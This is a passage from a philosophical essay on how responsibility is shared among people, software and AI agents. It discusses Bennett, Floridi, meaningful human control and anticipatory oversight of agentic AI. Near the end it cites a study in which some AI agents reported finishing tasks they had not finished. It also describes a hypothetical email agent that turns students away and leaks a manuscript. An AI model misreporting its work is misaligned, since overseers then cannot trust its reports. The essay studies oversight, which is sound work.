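In her telling, several generators in Ohio and Michigan shut down for unrelated reasons, which changed how power flowed along the transmission lines. A brush fire burnt one line, others touched trees, and the load shifted to the remaining lines, which then overloaded. Along Lake Erie, twenty generators disconnected within a minute. Power flowing along the lake's southern shore reversed direction and ran in a loop from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan. Over a hundred power plants shut down, including 22 nuclear reactors.

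One cause was a shortage of reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, current and voltage rise and fall like waves. When the waves are in step, they deliver active power, which lights lamps. The motors in fridges and air conditioners also need reactive power, in which the waves are out of step. Reactive power does not turn the motor, but it maintains the voltage that the whole grid relies on. It also fades over distance, so power plants should produce it near where people use it. They can do this easily, but it leaves them less power to sell. After a 1992 American law opened up long-distance trading in electricity, the lines carried heavier loads and consumed more reactive power, but the transmission companies had no authority to make the plants supply it.

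Bennett calls the grid an assemblage, a term she takes from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. It means a group of very different things that produce effects together with nobody in charge. She defines agency as the power to make a difference that calls for a response, and she thinks electrons, trees, wildfires, energy traders and members of Congress all have some of it. She grants that humans can form intentions and reflect on what they do, but thinks these abilities determine less of the outcome than people suppose. She therefore concludes that individuals are "simply incapable of bearing full responsibility for their effects".

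A person is still responsible for how she responds to the assemblages she finds herself in. She can try to leave harmful ones and join better ones. Bennett compares her to someone riding a bicycle on a gravel road, who can throw her weight to one side but does not fully control where the bicycle goes.

Few people have ever thought that being fully responsible for something requires being its only cause. A burglar who relies on an open window and an empty street is still responsible for the burglary. Bennett's description of the blackout also leaves out some of what people did. The joint American and Canadian task force found in its 2004 final report that the Ohio company FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath its high-voltage lines. Bennett's phrase "wire-tree encounters" is accurate, but it leaves out that someone was responsible for trimming the trees. The alarm software in FirstEnergy's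 control room had also failed without anyone noticing, so the operators did not realise for more than an hour that they were losing the grid.

She acknowledges that her view has awkward supporters, since FirstEnergy's directors were also keen to conclude that nobody was really to blame. The media scholar Cubitt (2010) complained that she had left out the deregulated energy market. This is unfair to the chapter in *Vibrant Matter*, which discusses deregulation at length, but his comparison with California is a problem for her view. He counts one serious rolling blackout there before the state deregulated its market, and 38 between December 2000 and June 2001. Recordings later showed traders at the energy company Enron asking staff at a power plant to find a reason to shut it down. Electricity was as hard to control in California's grid as in Ohio's, but in California some of the people involved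 were cutting off the power on purpose.

### Software that interprets

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who trained as a chemist, agrees that people act within assemblages but does not want to treat all matter alike. In *Unthought* (2017) she defined cognition as a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning. This does not require consciousness. Plants qualify, as do many computer systems, but a glacier does not, because it has no way to interpret anything or choose between options. Hayles reserves the word "actor" for things that can. (She calls glaciers and the like "agents", which is confusing, as most writers would do it the other way round.)

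A cognitive assemblage is an arrangement of people and other interpreters, together with the material forces they use. Hayles's example is the traffic control centre in Los Angeles. Sensors under the road detect cars, software adjusts the timing of the lights, and engineers watch the results and step in when something unusual happens. Millions of drivers respond to the lights without thinking about any of this. Hayles thinks that anyone who wants to improve such an arrangement should look for points where intervening would change how the whole works. People are responsible for finding and using those points.

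*Bacteria to AI* (2025) widens the theory into what Hayles calls an integrated cognitive framework, which covers living things from bacteria to humans and also some forms of AI. She thinks the climate crisis shows that people have little reason to be proud of their superior intelligence.

Hayles's distinction between things that interpret information and things that don't is useful, because a program that responds to forecasts differs from a river in ways that matter to anyone trying to prevent an accident. But a bacterium that swims towards sugar also interprets information, and no one expects it to justify its movements, so this ability is not enough to make something answerable for what it does.

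### Responsibility as the ability to respond

Karen Barad, a physicist turned philosopher, and Donna Haraway, a biologist turned historian of science, sometimes write "responsibility" as "response-ability". In *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007), Barad argued that people and things become what they are through their relations, rather than existing separately first and then interacting. Barad calls this "intra-action", and therefore treats agency as something that happens in a relation, not something anyone owns.

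Barad also wrote about ultrasound, and was troubled that the image makes the foetus look self-sufficient when it depends on a pregnant woman's body. Those who make and use the image are responsible for where they draw the boundary around the foetus and for what they exclude. This duty is demanding because most people who use a picture or a screen never ask what it leaves out.

In *When Species Meet* (2008), Haraway retold a scene from a children's novel by Nancy Farmer. At a research station in Zimbabwe, scientists use guinea pigs to feed biting flies, and the animals' old caretaker puts his own arm among the flies to share their pain. Haraway argued that people who decide that the benefits of such experiments outweigh the harm remain responsible to the animals. They have to keep learning what hurts the animals and be willing to change what they do, though she did not conclude that all such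 experiments must stop.

Haraway's account partly explains how a person can be answerable to a creature that cannot ask for reasons. A guinea pig can flinch, and someone who knows guinea pigs can notice. But the account is less helpful if nobody at the station notices, because everyone there could have responded and it does not determine which of them has to explain why no one did.

Rosi Braidotti, a philosopher at Utrecht, pays more attention to differences in power. She argues in *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (Braidotti, 2025) that nobody is "just human", because people live entangled with bacteria, animals and now algorithms. Her ethics has a collective subject, which she describes as a "cooperative trans-species effort". Writers who put life in general (*zoe*) at the centre quote this description, for example in *Posthuman Affirmative Business Ethics*.

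Braidotti nevertheless refuses to speak of a single "we" that AI threatens or improves, since some people own the systems and others have to get past facial recognition at a border. An appeal to defend humanity as a whole can hide this difference, and she suspects it often serves the owners. She wants democratic accountability for technology companies and regulation along the lines the European Commission has proposed. Her short essay does not explain who should answer for a particular harm, but its opening paragraph names Elon Musk, so her posthumanism evidently does not stop her from singling people out.

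### If everything acts, does anyone answer?

Barbetta's version of the main objection is that if the driver, the sensors, the software, the engineers and the stationary truck are all responsible together for the fire engine crash, the word "responsible" no longer singles anyone out, and it is hard to see what use it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a causal connection to the outcome as only one of the usual conditions of moral responsibility. Anything with agency in Latour's or Bennett's sense meets that condition but need not meet the others.

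Andreas Malm, a Swedish writer on the history of fossil fuels, argued in *The Progress of This Storm* (2018) that agency requires a mind with aims. He accepted that the properties of coal matter a great deal to the climate, but he attributed the mining to the companies that did it. In his view, a theory that treats coal as one actor among many helps those companies avoid blame.

Malm thinks that humans are part of nature and consist of the same substance as things, but have different properties, including the ability to form intentions. This is a good answer to Bennett, who defends the agency of assemblages partly by attacking the belief that humans exist at least in part outside the material order. One can reject that belief and still think that the difference between a trader and a tree matters when assigning responsibility for a blackout.

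In "Artifacts Have Consequences, Not Agency" (2017), the anthropologist Alf Hornborg considers talk of active objects a kind of fetishism, in Marx's sense of mistaking a relation between people for a power in a thing. A machine seems productive by itself only to someone who overlooks the cheap labour and raw materials from elsewhere that keep it running. Similarly, AI seems to work unaided only to someone who overlooks the data workers whom Guest describes. Hornborg would keep the distinction between things that feel, including guinea pigs as well as people, and things that do not. His objection to posthumanism is therefore not a defence of anthropocentrism.

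In *Moral agency without responsibility?* (2020), Fritz, Brandt and colleagues applied the objection to the philosophers of computing Verbeek, Deborah Johnson and Luciano Floridi. Floridi has argued that software can be a moral agent without being to blame for anything. Fritz and colleagues accept that what computers do can matter morally. But they argue that only humans should be called moral agents, and that a good explanation distinguishes the entities in a human-computer interaction and the different ways in which each causes things.

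Their second point is right, but their first is stronger than it needs to be. On the separation argument, moral agency depends on capacities, not species, so some future system might qualify. Until then, calling a program a moral agent misleads people into expecting someone who can explain himself.

Malm and Hornborg also make a political prediction that describing things as active will help powerful people escape responsibility. The case of FirstEnergy's directors supports this, but Braidotti is a counterexample, and neither critic offers systematic evidence. The logical objection is stronger, though it is a much more serious problem for Bennett than for Verbeek, who gives both users and designers definite duties.

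### Neither mastery nor a flat ontology

Bennett replies that her theory widens the search for the sources of a harm. Someone who has found a villain tends to stop looking, and may overlook other causes, such as a rule that made reactive power unprofitable. She also fears that a politics of blame turns into a politics of revenge, and mentions the treatment of Osama bin Laden and Saddam Hussein. She does not want to abolish outrage, and at the end of the chapter she allows that it might sometimes be wiser to understate the agency of things to hold particular people to account.

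That concession fits badly with the rest of Bennett's argument. She calls strong responsibility "empirically false" and feels that invoking it is tinged with injustice. If so, it would be odd to recommend it when it is useful. It makes more sense to say that several people can each be responsible for their own part, which is compatible with everything she found about the grid.

Buongiorno and Chiaramonte, two Italian scholars, offer a better reply because they accept much of the objection. They mainly criticise digital humanism, a movement that published a manifesto in Vienna in 2019 and wants humans at the centre of the digital world. Much like critics of human-centred AI, they object that it treats "human values" as universal and ranks humans above machines and other living things. But they also reject a flat ontology, the view that humans are one type of object among many, with no special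 place. They worry that people who accept this view will no longer be able to take responsibility for damage. In a footnote, they say *Vibrant Matter* seems to run this risk.

Buongiorno and Chiaramonte draw their middle position partly from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who wrote around 1960 that a manufactured object begins a "free adventure" once it leaves its maker. It may prove useful in ways nobody planned, but it may also estrange people from their own work. Simondon called this a "fundamental ambivalence". Buongiorno and Chiaramonte take it to mean that machines have some agency and that people must still supervise them, both to prevent users from disowning the consequences and because machines need people to program them and interpret their data. They also take from Latour the idea that one can stop treating humans and things as separate realms while still distinguishing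 between them.

To say how responsibility should be shared, they turn to the lawyers Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, who in 2022 distinguished three risks:

- Autonomy risk arises when someone delegates a task and the software makes a decision he could not foresee, such as a purchasing program that agrees to a terrible contract.
- Association risk arises when a person and a program work so closely together that no one can separate their contributions.
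- Interconnectivity risk arises when many algorithms affect one another, as they do in financial markets, and nobody can trace the harm to any of them.

Beckers and Teubner propose different liability rules for autonomous algorithms, human-machine hybrids and interconnected systems. This is an advance on Latour because a court could apply these rules. Their proposal also shows that we can take the machine's contribution seriously and still ask which human arrangement produced the danger.

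Buongiorno and Chiaramonte go further and look favourably on a proposal in the European Parliament, by Mady Delvaux, to treat the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" that would have to pay for the damage they cause. Otherwise, they argue, victims may go without compensation, and courts will pretend that people did what machines did. The concern for victims is a good reason for compulsory insurance. But a robot's money has to come from a person or a company, and paying a claim does not explain what happened. A utility might also welcome the chance to fund an electronic person that would be held liable in its place for harm to fish.

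### The operator and her program

All of these theorists would rightly look beyond the operator in the invented dam case. Latour would trace how the utility handed a scheduler's job to a program, and would find that the screen had a script in which her part was to press "accept". But he calls both her and the program actants, and nothing in his vocabulary explains why she, rather than the program, should attend the inquiry. Anyone who uses it has to find that explanation elsewhere.

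Verbeek would notice that her screen presents the river as a supply of megawatts. If the utility added a camera on the gravel banks, whether fish are stranded would become something she decides about, much as the scan gives parents a decision they did not have before. She can also think about how the screen affects her judgement and ask for a better screen. The program cannot do that, so Verbeek can distinguish her from the program.

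Bennett can too, though she says little about it and prefers to discuss the electricity market. The operator is like the cyclist in her example, who can lean to one side. The operator can reject the schedule or ask for a slower cut in the flow. Choosing whether to stay in a harmful assemblage takes the kind of reflection that Bennett grants to humans.

Hayles draws the line between the river, which interprets nothing, and the operator, the program and the salmon, which all interpret. This distinction helps in finding where to intervene, and it would lead an investigator quickly to the program's goal and the records it learned from. It does not help much when an angler wants an explanation, because the operator and the program are on the same side of the line.

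Haraway would emphasize that someone could have walked down to the banks at dawn and seen the pools drying out. That person could have been the operator or a biologist whom the utility never hired. Barad would ask who decided to exclude the fish from consideration. Braidotti would ask who owned the dam and who profited from the evening release, and would probably soon lose interest in the operator. Each of these questions leads to a person or a company, but response-ability alone does not determine the order in which to call on them.

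Buongiorno and Chiaramonte would probably classify the case as association risk, because the schedule needed both the program's calculation and the operator's click to take effect. They would divide the liability without treating the program and the operator as the same kind of contributor. If the utility then attached a chatbot to the program, the chatbot could produce a fluent account of why the flow had to fall at midnight. The angler would still be entitled to ask which manager took responsibility for that account and whether that manager would now change the schedule.

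## Distributed responsibility without fault

Latour and Bennett spread agency across networks of people and things, but neither gave a rule for distributing responsibility. Luciano Floridi has proposed a rule that makes everyone who contributed to a harm fully responsible for it, even if nobody intended the harm or was careless. He reached this rule by first loosening the definition of a moral agent and later loosening the conditions for responsibility.

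### Moral agents without minds

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent must be interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning it can also change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which it changes state, usually by learning. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. This definition is much looser than the usual one. It doesn't require free will or feelings, so animals, companies and some software qualify.

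Whether something meets the three conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Floridi's later chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, illustrates this with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a board position and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. To make a move, someone picks a bead at random from the box for the current position. They remove a bead for each move Menace played when it loses and add beads for those moves when it draws or wins, so that after enough games it never loses.

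Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees a player that doesn't learn. Over a whole tournament, they can see it learn, and at that level Menace is an agent. But anyone who can look inside the boxes sees only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace isn't an agent.

Floridi applies the same reasoning to commercial software, whose users can't read the code. This has the awkward result that a company could turn its program into a moral agent by keeping the code secret. He thinks people can rank levels of abstraction by how well they serve a purpose. But an accident investigator would surely want to see the code and the training records, and at that level software is least likely to count as an agent. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the method to argue against Floridi and Sanders. A designer can see the table of rules that controls a program,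 and the paper argues that if the program cannot modify that table, it is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

Floridi and Sanders avoid blaming software by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source of that harm, but responsible only if it also had the right mental states, such as an intention. Floridi's example is Oedipus, who tried hard not to kill his father but did, and so was accountable for the death but not responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog is likewise the source of a good deed, though to the dog it is a game. Being accountable in this sense requires much less than being answerable, since the source of a harm may be unable to explain anything.

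People can still act against an agent that they can't blame. Floridi calls this "censorship", in a sense unrelated to suppressing speech. The mildest form is to monitor and modify the agent. If that isn't enough, people can disconnect it from the network or, as a last resort, delete it without a backup. Antivirus programs offer similar options for an infected file. Floridi compares such re-engineering to raising a river's banks after a flood, which isn't punishment either.

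People also have to decide when censorship is called for. Floridi considers an agent good as long as it stays within some tolerance, so an email filter might qualify if it misfiles no more than an agreed percentage of messages. For the dam's scheduling program, the tolerance could be a number of stranded fish. People have to choose that number, though software can measure whether the program has exceeded it.

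Floridi nevertheless considers it outdated to think that investigators can always trace a program's behaviour back to particular people. Large teams write software, they use components of uncertain origin, and programs interact in ways nobody foresaw. The first two reasons are the problem of many hands again. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that every responsibility gap in AI is either a problem of many hands or a problem of collective responsibility.

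### How harmless acts become a harm

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) returns to the problem of many hands, focusing on harms that result from actions that are each morally neutral, as when each herder grazes a few animals on a common pasture and together they ruin it. Ethical analysis tends to miss such cases because it focuses on intentions, which don't add up the way causes do. If Alice and Bob intend different things and their actions together cause a disaster, it does not follow that they intended the disaster.

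Floridi therefore begins with whatever suffered the harm. He compares the options in ethics to judging the cook, the cooking or the cooked, and chooses the cooked. One can tell that a river full of dying fish is in a worse state than it was yesterday without knowing anything about who changed it. His procedure then has five steps:

1. Identify the harm.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
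3. Treat each agent in the network as equally and fully responsible, unless it can show that it wasn't involved.
4. Change what the network does, so that the outcome improves.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

The third step resembles strict liability in law, under which the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for the damage it causes even if nobody was negligent. "Fully" means that each of five contributors bears the whole responsibility rather than a fifth of it, and that responsibility belongs to each member and never to the network as such. Floridi thus avoids Barbetta's objection to making a whole assemblage responsible.

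He takes the idea of passing responsibility back through a network from machine learning. When a neural network gives a wrong answer, a procedure called back propagation works backwards from the error and adjusts the strength of each connection. The analogy is imperfect because back propagation adjusts each connection according to how much changing it would affect the error, rather than treating all connections as equally at fault. If anything, it is a better model for unequal shares of responsibility.

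The remaining ingredient is common knowledge, which means that everyone in a group knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement can create it. Floridi expects that if all the members know in advance that each will be fully responsible for a harm, they will restrain themselves and one another, which may prevent the harm.

Two Dutch court cases illustrate the rule and an exception to it. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that when a third joins a pair, each of them is fully responsible, because any of them can easily end the violation by dropping back. On the river Merwede, up to three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth tied up alongside, the court ruled in 1931 that only its owner was responsible, because the other three boats would have been much harder to move. Exceeding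 the limit took all four boats, but that was not enough to make all four owners responsible.

### The dam in numbers

The invented dam case shows why a rule like this might be useful. Suppose that the river normally carries 20 units of water after midnight, and that young fish strand if the flow falls below 14. The legal minimum is 8. Each party's decision takes 2 units out of the river. The utility's goal holds water back for the morning, when electricity is expensive. The developer's default settings keep the reservoir a little fuller than necessary. The regulator's permit allows a further reduction, and the grid company's request for extra evening power uses up water that would have flowed later. The operator may or may not trim the schedule by another 2 units when she accepts it. (Real decisions would overlap more than this, and she could also have rejected the whole schedule.)

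| Decisions taking 2 units each | Flow after midnight | Result | Flow if one party had held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | fish survive | 16: fish survive |
| 4 | 12 | fish strand | 14: fish survive |
| 5 | 10 | fish strand | 12: fish still strand |

Courts often decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened but for that act. This "but for" test works well with four contributions. If any one party had not contributed, the flow would have been 14 and the fish would have lived, so all four parties caused the stranding.

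If the operator also trims the schedule, the river is drier, but the test identifies no cause at all. The utility can truthfully say that without its 2 units the flow would still have been only 12, and every other contributor can say the same about its own share. Adding a contributor has made the harm worse and excused all the others. This result must be wrong, because something caused the fish to strand.

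Under Floridi's rule, everyone who took water is fully responsible in both cases. But applying the rule requires first knowing who belongs to the network. Floridi calls this step conceptually uncontroversial, though hard in practice, and leaves the choice of a theory of causation to later work. With five contributions, however, this step is controversial. If investigators used the "but for" test to identify the network, they would find no members, and nobody would be responsible under the rule.

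The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in 1985. Under his test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Any four of the five decisions were enough to strand the fish. Each was necessary to its set of four, because three alone would have left the flow at 14, so all five decisions count as causes.

The rule also affects what the parties have reason to do beforehand. If four others are each going to take 2 units, a grid company that holds back alone gives up power and saves no fish, because at least two parties have to hold back. If each knows that all of them will be fully responsible, the grid company has a reason to call the utility and agree on a joint reduction. However, the parties can't learn from the rule that fish strand below 14 units, so someone has to measure that threshold.

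### Fairness to the blameless

An obvious objection is that faultless responsibility is unfair to people who did nothing wrong. Floridi partly agrees, since he thinks that in some tragic situations people are responsible for things they could not have prevented. He cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who held that people can be responsible for the outcomes of their actions even when those outcomes were bad luck. In other situations, Floridi argues, common knowledge makes up for some of the unfairness, because people know the rule and can adapt to it, as Dutch cyclists do.

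Holding everyone involved equally and fully responsible helps only people who are able to adapt. Floridi imagines two cyclists chained together on their way to a locksmith when a third rides up beside them. They know the law against riding three abreast but can't avoid breaking it. He also notes that a successful executive can challenge an immoral policy or resign, while a young employee may not be able to. In such cases he would make responsibility proportional to a person's ability to avoid the outcome. This concession is sensible, but it makes equal and full responsibility only a starting point.

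Floridi also leaves unclear what the blameless are responsible for. He first describes the members of a network as blameable or praisable for the result, but later explains that the aim is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish anyone. The second version is more plausible, since blame would contradict the word "faultless". If "faultless responsibility" means answerability, like that of the driver who skidded on black ice, and a duty to do better next time, it is reasonable to ask it of all five parties at the dam.

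Floridi worries more about excessive caution. Some prudent cyclists may stop riding in pairs, which leaves the road to the reckless. If using a common pasture even once made a herder fully responsible for its ruin, nobody would use it. He suggests insurance and other incentives to encourage people to take reasonable risks. At the dam, a grid company afraid of being held responsible for harm to fish might ask for too little power on a cold night.

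Floridi expects that the more people are responsible for a harm, the more likely one of them is to call for care, but the opposite may also happen. In the late 1960s, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed others were present. Floridi's rule is supposed to prevent this by holding each person fully responsible, rather than responsible for a share. It might work, but he offers no evidence beyond the two Dutch rulings, which show only that courts can apply such a rule.

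### Can the program be one of the responsible?

Floridi's network can include software. He requires its members to regulate their own actions, interact and learn, and he thinks some artificial agents can. In 2004 he treated such agents as accountable but not responsible, so he seems to have moved some way towards treating them as responsible too.

Hyungrae Noh's "Beyond the Responsibility Gap" (*Topoi*, 2025) defends a version of this idea called "distributed non-anthropocentric responsibility". According to a press release from Pusan National University in South Korea, where Noh is a philosopher, humans and AI share responsibility under this theory for harm that AI causes. Programmers, developers and users have a duty to deal with such harm even if they did not foresee or intend it.

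Applying the rule to people is attractive because they could no longer excuse themselves by saying "We couldn't have known what it would do." Applying it to software is harder to make sense of. The dam's scheduling program cannot know that it will be responsible, let alone that the grid company knows this, so Floridi's common knowledge has no effect on it. Its behaviour changes only when someone retrains it. Any responsibility the rule assigns to the program therefore falls in practice on whoever can retrain it or turn it off.

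Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities, because designers build purposes into them that affect what users do, but not moral agents, because they have no intentions of their own. To understand a harm, one has to look at the designer, the system and the user together, but only the designer and the user can be responsible for it. Brey (2014) similarly suggests that technologies are "moral factors", which influence what happens without being moral agents. Both "moral entity" and "moral factor" describe the scheduling program well, and an inquiry could examine it closely without treating it as a moral agent.

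Machine learning poses some difficulty for Johnson's position. She and Mario Verdicchio replied in 2018 that even machines that learn depend heavily on the people who design and train them. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, quotes this reply and concludes that responsibility should always fall on the maker or the user. Balogh says a guide dog can share responsibility because dogs have a nature of their own before anyone trains them.

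Whether something is responsible doesn't seem to depend on where its nature came from. Children depend on other people for their upbringing and still grow up to be responsible. The scheduling program isn't responsible, because it cannot respond to moral reasons, and that would be true even if nobody had made it. Johnson and Verdicchio also remark that human coders wrote the instructions in a robot's software. That fits conventional programs better than trained neural networks, in which nobody wrote the millions of numbers that determine the output. Designers and trainers can still be responsible for such a network, since they decided to train it and chose the data.

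### Unequal shares

All five parties at the dam took the same 2 units of water, so if some are more responsible than others, the difference can't come from the size of their contributions. Naoe (2025), in *Transformation of the Concept of Responsibility in Human-Artifacts Networks*, proposes that responsibility lies unevenly across a network and depends on people's roles. Naoe builds on theories of technological mediation like Verbeek's, and thinks the traditional picture of an autonomous individual assumes that people can predict and control the consequences of their actions, but in networks of people and artefacts they often can't. They still have roles, though, and Naoe wants a critical public debate about what those roles should require.

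At the dam, the utility would have the largest share of responsibility because it chose the program's goal and could have hired a biologist. The regulator's job included knowing how much water a salmon river needs. The developer should at least have told the utility that the training records contained nothing about fish. The grid company knew only that it was short of power, and the operator knew only what her screen showed.

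This is fairer than five equal responsibilities, and close to Floridi's result after he adjusts for people's ability to avoid a harm. The two approaches differ when a role is missing, as at the dam, where nobody had the job of watching the gravel banks. If responsibility comes only from assigned roles, all five parties might be able to show that they did what their role required, and no one would be responsible for the fish. Under Floridi's default, all five are responsible because they took water, and each must explain why its share of the responsibility should be smaller. The utility would find this hardest, since it decided which jobs existed.

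## Theories that keep people answerable for systems they do not steer step by step

The operator at the dam saw a schedule every afternoon and could reject it. Suppose the utility replaces the program with an AI agent that moves the gates every few minutes all night and sells the electricity as it goes. This is agentic AI, which pursues a goal through many steps without asking for approval at each one. With no schedule to accept, no particular person decides to cut the flow at midnight. Several philosophers argue that people can still be answerable for such a system, but they disagree about whether that depends on what people do before it starts, on what they owe others afterwards, or on keeping some decisions away from it altogether.

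### Tracking and tracing

Article 36, a British campaign group, put forward "meaningful human control" as a slogan in the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. Many scholars and officials endorsed it before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started by observing that a person in the loop may control very little, for example if her whole task is to push a button whenever a light goes on.

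Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory extends Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, on which a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it was her own and responded to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's head, but the extended theory counts the machine as part of the process. In the same way, someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and can't blame it for the result.

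They set two conditions for meaningful human control. The first is tracking. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge: you know it is raining only if you would not believe it if it were dry. A machine has to track both the relevant facts about its surroundings and the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it.

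Good results do not prove that a system tracks the right thing. One image program was very good at telling wolves from huskies, but it had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow and the huskies were not. It would have labelled a husky in a snowy field as a wolf.

The dam's old scheduling program tracked the price of electricity but not the fish, because no fact about them could have changed the release.

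The second condition, tracing, requires that someone can follow the outcome back to at least one person who was in a position to answer for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he could control whether he drank before driving. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) divides the condition into three parts. At least one person must have taken part in designing or using the system, that person must have the abilities the role calls for, and they must be aware of the role and the responsibility it brings.

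Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracing with airliners, which carry systems that swerve to avoid a collision. In a split-second emergency the pilot should normally let the system act, and by then it is too late to study how it works. The pilot therefore has a duty before take-off to check, or have someone else check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check, he may be responsible for a crash he could no longer prevent. If an engineer's bad work made the problem impossible for him to find, the responsibility goes back to the engineer. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

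This gives the dam operator a modest duty she did not seem to have before. Although she could not have known about the fish that evening, she could have asked, when she took the job, whether her screen would show the kinds of harm she was supposed to prevent.

A system can meet one condition without the other. A trading program might serve everyone's purposes for years even though nobody understands it. An engineer might understand the dam's program perfectly, including that it ignores fish.

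### Near and remote reasons

Most actions have many reasons behind them, and it matters which ones a system tracks. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged these reasons on a scale from near to remote. When a self-driving car steers right, the driver's near reason may be to leave the motorway. Her more remote reasons may include getting home, going to bed early and doing her job well the next day. A car can respond faultlessly to the near reasons, slowing for pedestrians and merging smoothly, and still rush home a passenger who would rather arrive late and relaxed.

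Veluwenkamp objects that intentions and plans are not really reasons, because people can be wrong about what they have reason to do. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, philosophers call that her motivating reason. But if the forecast was wrong, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella, because nothing counts in favour of taking it. He argues that a system under meaningful human control has to track normative reasons. Theories of responsibility were developed to explain why, for instance, an addict with an irresistible craving is not in control. The addict acts on a motivating reason but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

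I think this is the most important amendment to the theory, because without it a system that faithfully carried out a manager's confused or callous wishes would meet the theory's standard.

 

The amendment can also make tracking useless for identifying who is responsible. If a child in the road is a reason for the driver to brake, it is equally a reason for the designer to make the car brake, and for anyone else who could help to do so. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are shared in this way, so we cannot work out who is responsible for the car from the fact that it tracks them. Veluwenkamp considers three ways out and prefers to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, and tracking to decide whether the system responds to what matters. This division is sensible, and it resembles the separation between whose interests count and who must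 answer for them.

### Writing the reasons down first

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the distinction between near and remote reasons to software that acts all day on somebody's behalf. In their main example, called the Secretary Agent, the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines the less important ones, getting through dozens of items an hour. If she approves each action, she may as well answer the messages herself, but if she only checks overall patterns now and then, she may discover a problem too late.

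Over one week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a decent reason, such as a taken slot or short notice. But students tend to ask at short notice, while journalists and collaborators book ahead, so most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The group leader would be appalled by the pattern, although she might not object to any single refusal. Similarly, the agent may have a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, but after half a dozen times the manuscript is no longer confidential.

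Baum and colleagues propose that the person using an AI agent write down her remote reasons before the agent starts, in what they call a normative agenda. Managers have long worked roughly this way, setting goals and limits for a subordinate and judging the results later. But a human secretary picks up unwritten expectations from colleagues and can say, when asked, whether she understands why something matters. Nobody can rely on an AI agent to do either, so more of the agenda has to be explicit.

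The agenda has four kinds of content:

- Purposes, such as keeping up with correspondence, and which purpose wins when two conflict.
- Authorisation boundaries, such as which files the agent may send and to whom.
- Considerations, which are values and commitments to weigh when the rules run out, such as her duty to her students.
- Escalation triggers, which are conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her.

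It cannot cover every case, because reasons can cancel one another. For example, the agent is normally allowed to decline requests from journalists she doesn't know, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator now writing for a newspaper. No one could list every such exception in advance.

The group leader therefore has to keep revising the agenda. She writes it in the specification phase, the agent works within it in the action phase, and in the inspection phase she reads what the agent did and changes the agenda for the next round. Inspection often reveals priorities she hadn't thought to write down. For example, she may realize she wants students to come before journalists only after seeing a week in which they didn't. People affected by the agent's decisions should also have a chance to object during inspection.

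The theory requires software that can hold reasons and exceptions as well as a list of banned actions. Its records must be clear, and short enough that people have time to read them. Changes to the agenda must take effect quickly. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet these requirements, and cite a 2026 study in which some agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. They conclude that people should put off high-risk uses until the software meets the standard, rather than lower the standard to fit the software. The theory therefore also makes people answerable for deciding to deploy an agent that nobody can oversee.

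### Four failures and a strict duty to answer

An agenda can fail at four points, which Baum and colleagues use to work out who should answer for a failure. The examples here apply their scheme to the students.

| Failure | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The group leader never writes that students have priority | The group leader |
| Translation | She writes it, but the software cannot represent a priority that has exceptions | The provider of the software |
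| Compliance | The software represents the priority, and the agent turns students away regardless | The provider |
| Inspection | The records show the pattern, but she does not read them | The group leader, or the provider if the records were unreadable |

Someone can also suffer when none of these failures occurs. For example, a confidential draft might leak through an exchange that no one could have predicted, even though the agenda was careful, the software followed it, and the group leader read the records. On Matthias's view, this would be a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues say that the group leader is still answerable, under what their co-author Maximilian Kiener calls strict moral answerability. Like strict liability in law, it does not require intention, recklessness or negligence.

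The philosopher David Shoemaker argues against this kind of view. He thinks a person is answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, and nobody has an opportunity to respond to what they could not foresee. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The group leader had no chance to stop that particular leak, but she did have a chance to take precautions against leaks in general, and taking precautions is already a response to the reasons against leaking.

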